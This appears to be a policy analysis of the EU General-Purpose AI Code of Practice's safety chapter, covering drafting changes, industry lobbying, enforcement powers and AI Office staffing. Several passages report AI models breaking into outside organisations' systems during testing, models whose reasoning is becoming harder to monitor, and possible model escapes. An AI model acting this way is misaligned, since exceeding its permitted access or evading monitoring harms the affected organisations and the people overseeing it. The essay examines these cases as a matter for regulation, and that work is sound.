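The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final chapter has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging overlapping commitments, which Microsoft had requested. Outside assessment, for instance, no longer has its own commitment as it did in the third draft, although the duty itself is stricter than it was in December 2024.

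The chapter lost more detail when the drafters removed its key performance indicators (KPIs). The second draft had dozens of these, most with a numerical target, and the drafters described them as preliminary. For example, at least 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier had to be state-of-the-art, and half had to have been reproduced. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no KPIs, and the drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

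The drafters were right to drop some of the targets. One was for a company to spend at least 75% as many engineering hours drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as it spent on its largest project outside safety. If that project took 40,000 hours, the target would be 30,000. A company that built automated tools and did the same work in 10,000 hours would miss the target, while a competitor that wasted 30,000 hours would meet it. Microsoft similarly argued that percentages of engineering hours could lock in current methods and discourage automation.

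Other losses are harder to justify. The second draft required companies to define their risk tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and to follow any guidance from the AI Office on what level of risk was unacceptable. The final measure on tiers has no common scale. The second draft also defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best. This would have been awkward to apply because nobody polls those researchers, but it gave the AI Office a standard outside the company, which the final definition does not.

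Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed lobbying for weakening the Code. In a report that Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* summarises, they wrote that Big Tech "enjoyed structural advantages" from early in the process. Better access doesn't by itself prove influence, and Microsoft's two papers allow a rough check on how often one large company got its way:

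| Microsoft's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Drop the targets for engineering hours | Granted |
| Drop six-monthly assessments of the Framework | Granted; now yearly |
| Stop requiring reports of near misses | Largely granted, although a near miss can still force a company to update its Model Report |
| Replace fixed security steps with outcomes | Partly granted |
| Stop prescribing the qualifications of testing staff | Partly granted; a PhD is one of several examples |
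| Make outside evaluation optional | Refused |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the compulsory risks | Refused |

Microsoft got more of what it wanted on paperwork and methods than on the two requests that would have removed the most scrutiny. This doesn't show that its lobbying caused the changes, since other respondents may have asked for the same things and the drafters may have agreed for their own reasons.

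Industry's complaints also changed with the text. When the final Code appeared, the German digital association Bitkom said it was simpler than the early drafts but criticised its testing duties as very broad and vaguely worded. The vagueness is partly a result of what companies had asked for, because removing detail from a duty makes it vaguer.

### Principles first, rules later

Before the drafting began, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues published *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a general argument about how specific the rules for advanced AI should be. Markus Anderljung later became a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the governance part of the chapter. His role makes the paper a useful guide to the problem the drafters faced, but it isn't evidence that the paper shaped the Code, which nine people wrote under pressure from hundreds of others.

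The paper compares high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim.

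Rules are therefore better when the regulator knows what companies should do and that is unlikely to change soon. A requirement for 256-bit encryption meets both conditions, but a required test for loss of control meets neither, because researchers still disagree about what to measure. In the paper's view, principles and rules are the ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time.

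They recommend that governments start with principles, have regulators closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently build the regulators' expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific. This advice depends on the close supervision, because a company that interprets a broad principle unchecked is in much the same position as one that writes its own policy. The EU followed the sequence only in part, because the Commission couldn't enforce the duties during their first year.

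The recommendations assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and change rapidly. The speed at which OpenAI's models reached its top cyber tier supports the assumption of rapid change. How well the risks are understood now varies. Investigators can study real break-ins by AI agents, whereas the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control is less conclusive. Judged by understanding alone, the case for moving to rules is therefore stronger for cyber offence than for the other specified risks.

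Another assumption is that many safety practices are immature. That was a fair description in 2024, but it now fits filters for dangerous biological requests less well than methods for keeping control of a model that tries to evade oversight.

Their remaining major assumption is that the companies are best placed to develop better safety practices. This holds for safeguards inside a model, which outsiders usually can't modify, but it is weaker for testing and security, where outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute and RAND have made important contributions.

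The EU has begun to move along the spectrum in the direction the authors expected, through guidance such as the Commission's study of Commitment 8 and the AI Office's proposed scoring system for evaluators.

### The case for binding rules now

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued for binding rules in 2026. Anthropic's decision that year to drop its pledge to pause, partly because of competition, supports the same position. When each company interprets a principle for itself, competition still discourages caution, because the most cautious reading is also the most expensive to follow. A rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among companies the regulator can reach.

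The advice to begin with principles also has a drawback, because principles take more resources to enforce and so demand the most from a regulator when it is newest and has the fewest experts. Schuett and colleagues recognise this, which is why they want governments to build capacity urgently. But if that takes years, a few crude rules that a small staff can check may protect the public better than principles that nobody has time to enforce.

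The usual reply is that early rules go out of date or reward companies for ticking boxes, and the KPIs of December 2024 show that this is a real risk. One set a target of 100% for the share of commitments for which a company's Framework described procedures, which a company could have met by writing one sentence about each commitment. Another set larger companies a target of spending 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, which some could have met by relabelling existing projects.

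Yet the same draft contained rules that would still work two years later. The final text keeps the attacker that the draft took from RAND as the minimum that security must withstand. The proposal to reproduce half of the most important evaluations would still be useful because it doesn't depend on which tests are current, and a common scale for risk tiers could have been updated through guidance. The reply is convincing against targets that measure effort and rules that name particular tests, but much weaker against rules about who must check a company's work or how companies must describe their results so that a regulator can compare them.

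## Who decides whether a company's choices are good enough

Under the EU Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could accept that a signatory had carried out all ten commitments and still argue that it had breached Article 55. By contrast, if a UK service takes every measure Ofcom recommends for it, section 49 of the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to treat it as complying with the duties those measures cover.

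The Commission would find it awkward to argue that following the Code is not enough, having endorsed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Disputes are more likely to arise within the Code, over whether a safety margin was "appropriate" or a test was state-of-the-art. The AI Office has to judge how good a company's choice was, whereas Ofcom can find out whether a service scans for known abuse images by checking that the software is running.

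Ofcom makes more of the choices in advance and cannot then fault a service for following them, whereas in the EU the company makes more of the choices and the Commission can reject them later. The lack of a safe harbour suits the chapter, because if following the chapter proved compliance, a company could set lenient risk tiers, find its model acceptable under them and be legally safe.

### Harmonised standards

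Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, companies can use codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. Martino Lena and CSET have both described the Code as creating a presumption of compliance, but Article 55(2) gives that effect only to harmonised standards.

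| What the company does | What it gains | What the regulator can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Takes all of Ofcom's applicable measures | Ofcom must treat it as complying with the duties they cover | That it assessed its risks badly |
| Signs and follows the EU Code | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | That its choices were not appropriate, or that the Act requires more |
| Meets a harmonised standard | A presumption of conformity | That evidence overturns the presumption, or that the standard doesn't cover the duty |
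| Does neither in the EU | Nothing | That its own methods are inadequate |

No standard for systemic risk exists yet, so nobody can use the third row for it. Months after the Code appeared, the Commission had not requested one. The standards bodies began work on standards for high-risk AI systems in 2023 and missed their original 2025 deadline, so a standard for the most advanced models could take years. Security would be the easiest place to start, because the Code already has a detailed list of security measures.

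### What a signature is worth

The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to focus on whether they keep their commitments. It may also count those commitments in a company's favour when setting a fine.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. So a non-signatory will probably work through the Code anyway. For example, it isn't bound by the Code's ten-day limit for reporting a death, but if it took 30 days, it would have to explain why that was not an "undue delay" when signatories have ten days.

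Signing the Code hasn't always made companies forthcoming. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the Act requires. Some smaller providers had been more open. The official didn't name the hesitant companies, but most of the large ones had signed.

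By the summer, the European Commission was describing the year before enforcement more favorably, saying that most of the relevant providers were implementing the Code and that the AI Office had held technical dialogues with them to improve how they assess and reduce risk. Both accounts may be true, because a company can discuss its methods at length and still withhold documents.

### How "best practice" gets its meaning

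The Code defines best practice by what providers accept among themselves, and the state of the art as something that goes beyond it. Neither definition specifies which method a company should use today. Their meaning has to come from research, what companies do and how the AI Office responds.

Because the Code ties its standard to the forefront of research, the standard can rise without anyone amending the text. Suppose a company discovers that briefly retraining a model on a set of hacking tasks reveals abilities that clever prompting misses, and publishes the method. A competitor that still relies on prompting then has to justify that in its Model Report, because the forefront has moved. A list of approved methods from July 2025 would have let the competitor keep relying on prompting. The Code also defines best practice by which methods providers accept as the best, so a company can't defend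 a weak test just by showing that others use it.

But the companies decide which methods are accepted, and they have little reason to recognise one that would delay them by months. The standard can also fall. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in monitoring. If several competitors made the same decision, reasoning that people can monitor might stop counting as best practice, and the chapter would require less than it did in 2025 even though its text had not changed.

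The AI Office could reject a practice even if the whole industry follows it. Recital (i) of the Code calls for signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose, and the glossary's definition of "appropriate" requires a practice to be "suitable" for that purpose. A practice that doesn't reduce systemic risk isn't suitable, even if every provider accepts it.

The Office is also well placed to notice when one company falls behind. It receives every signatory's Model Reports, so it can ask one company why it skipped a test that another found useful. Companies see only what their competitors publish, so they can't make that comparison.

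The Commission's guidance can then make the answers firmer, as its October study did for Commitment 8, but this is slow. The Office held workshops with evaluators in December 2024 and April 2025, according to the European Commission's call for participants in a workshop on external evaluators. It didn't propose a scoring system until July 2026, and that system isn't final.

The EU's Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's reading. If a company challenges a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it. The court would decide whether the company had broken the Act, using the Code as evidence of what the Act requires.

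The optimistic view is more convincing for testing and security, where outsiders can show that a method has fallen behind, than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. No experiment can show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is too high, so there is no state of the art that would lead companies to lower their risk limits.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce its interpretations since 2 August 2026. The powers listed by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) each have their own article in the Act and form a rough sequence.

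Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a company just for refusing (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how these evaluations work. It allows the Commission to require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model, and may demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can specify how quickly the model must respond, so that a company can't grant access but make the tests too slow to finish.

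This is far more than the "adequate" access the Code guarantees to outside evaluators. If the Commission uses the power fully, its experts could repeat a company's tests and check whether they had drawn out the model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the regulation also covers the appointment of independent experts, so the Office doesn't have to rely only on its own staff.

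Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could recall models "in extreme cases". He also told the providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

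Article 101 caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This cap is well below Ofcom's, which is 10% of turnover.

To punish a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, which is harder to prove when a duty is loosely worded. If a company gives the AI Office its Model Report a month late without permission, the dates are strong evidence of negligence. If it chooses a safety margin of five points and the Office thinks ten would have been appropriate, the company can use its written justification to argue that it considered the matter carefully. Loosely worded duties are therefore easier to enforce by ordering a company to change its practice than by punishing it for past conduct.

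### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. Since the Commission listed 21 signatories in September, at least ten of the recipients had probably not signed the Code.

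Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU. The questions aren't public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in remarks that Bot Mutiny reprints that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The chapter leaves companies important choices in all three areas, such as how to show that an evaluator is independent.

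Some providers received no request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). She didn't name them or say whether they had signed the Code, so it is unclear whether the promised benefit of signing affected the Commission's decision.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

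That last question matters for the meaning of "best practice" because the Office is asking about a loss of monitoring before the industry treats it as normal. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Office as investigating the two companies, but by early December the Office had not announced formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The doubt about whether the Act covers models in internal testing now concerns more than these two companies. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

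Two members of the European Parliament have criticised the Office's performance. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This conflicts with the Commission official's statement that the company had informed the Commission before the incident became public. Axel Voss, a German member, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss's complaint is hard to judge after four months. The Office sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining the power to do so, but there is no public sign yet that it has changed anything a company does.

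### Who does the work

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a written reply Virkkunen gave to a member of Parliament before enforcement began (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people.

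The Commission was adding 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). *The New York Times* still reported about 40 people in the safety unit in late September, so the new staff may work elsewhere in the Office or may not all have started.

If ten companies each released four models a year that needed a Model Report, the Office would receive 40 reports, about one for each person in the safety unit. The unit could read them carefully and ask good questions, but its staff must also follow up incidents, write guidance and run or supervise evaluations. A thorough evaluation of one model could occupy several of them for weeks.

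The AI Office has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations. This could matter a great deal under a chapter that lets companies judge themselves, because a tester who thinks her employer dismissed a worrying result can tell the Office which records to request.

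Pay is a harder problem for the AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while top AI companies can pay technical staff more than $1 million. The Office has still recruited from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, so some experts will take the lower salary. But it would struggle to outbid AI companies for the few people who know how to test the newest models.

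### Enforcing against the companies' definitions

More staff wouldn't resolve Martino Lena's main criticism, that the Office enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over and can't easily compare. She argues that companies make value judgements throughout a model's development and present them as technical matters.

One of her examples is how OpenAI treated refusals when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. The model sometimes declined a task, which could mean that it was unable to do it or merely unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The following invented results show how much this matters. A model attempts 100 hacking tasks, completes 30, fails 50 and refuses 20:

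| How the company counts refusals | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| As successes | 50% |
| Left out of the total | 37.5% |
| As failures | 30% |

If a risk tier started at 45%, the model would reach it only under OpenAI's method, which is the most cautious of the three. A competitor could use another method and describe it just as honestly. The Code limits the problem by requiring testers to minimise under-elicitation, for instance by using a version of the model that rarely refuses, but it doesn't specify how to count any remaining refusals.

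Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points at which companies make such judgements. Each company would report what it decided at each point and on what principle. The Office wouldn't tell companies how to decide, but it could see which were consistent outliers and ask why. She argues that a first version could be ready quickly because her examples all come from public documents.

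The proposal would make companies' results easier to compare, and it wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a list of required tests. But a company could fully disclose a poor decision and still keep to it. Companies might also learn to answer with the same few safe paragraphs, as they could have done with some of the performance indicators that the drafters abandoned. The taxonomy would be most useful if the Office used the answers to issue guidance, for example by advising companies to report results under all three ways of counting refusals.

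The Office could try this without waiting for a new Code by using Article 91 to put the same questions to every provider of a model with systemic risk, including those that haven't signed the current Code. The answers would be confidential, so outside researchers couldn't challenge them as Martino Lena wants, but the Office could compare companies on the same terms.

Hungary has proposed a different remedy, putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. This would help most with what written reports leave out. A team on site could hear about a failed test the week it happened, and might learn of an unreleased model's escape without relying on the company to report it. The Commission can already demand employee-level access for an evaluation, so the main changes would be that officials stayed on site and could talk to staff every day.

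There are large practical obstacles to placing European officials permanently in AI companies' offices. Posting two at each of ten companies would take up half of the current safety unit. Most of the companies are American, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI, so it might object. Officials who spend years at a company may also come to see its risks as its staff do. Rotating them regularly would reduce this danger, but each new official would need time to learn how the company works.

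Embedded officials would still need a standard to apply. If a company's Framework accepts a certain risk, they could confirm that the company had measured the risk honestly, but they would have no official limit to compare it with. The open letter that The Future Society and others sent to EU leaders doesn't propose one either. It calls for better checks on companies' claims and for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Those steps would expose a company that misreported its results or ignored its own Framework. To act against a company that faithfully follows a lenient Framework, the Commission would have to argue that the Framework itself breaches the Act, which it has not yet publicly done against anyone.
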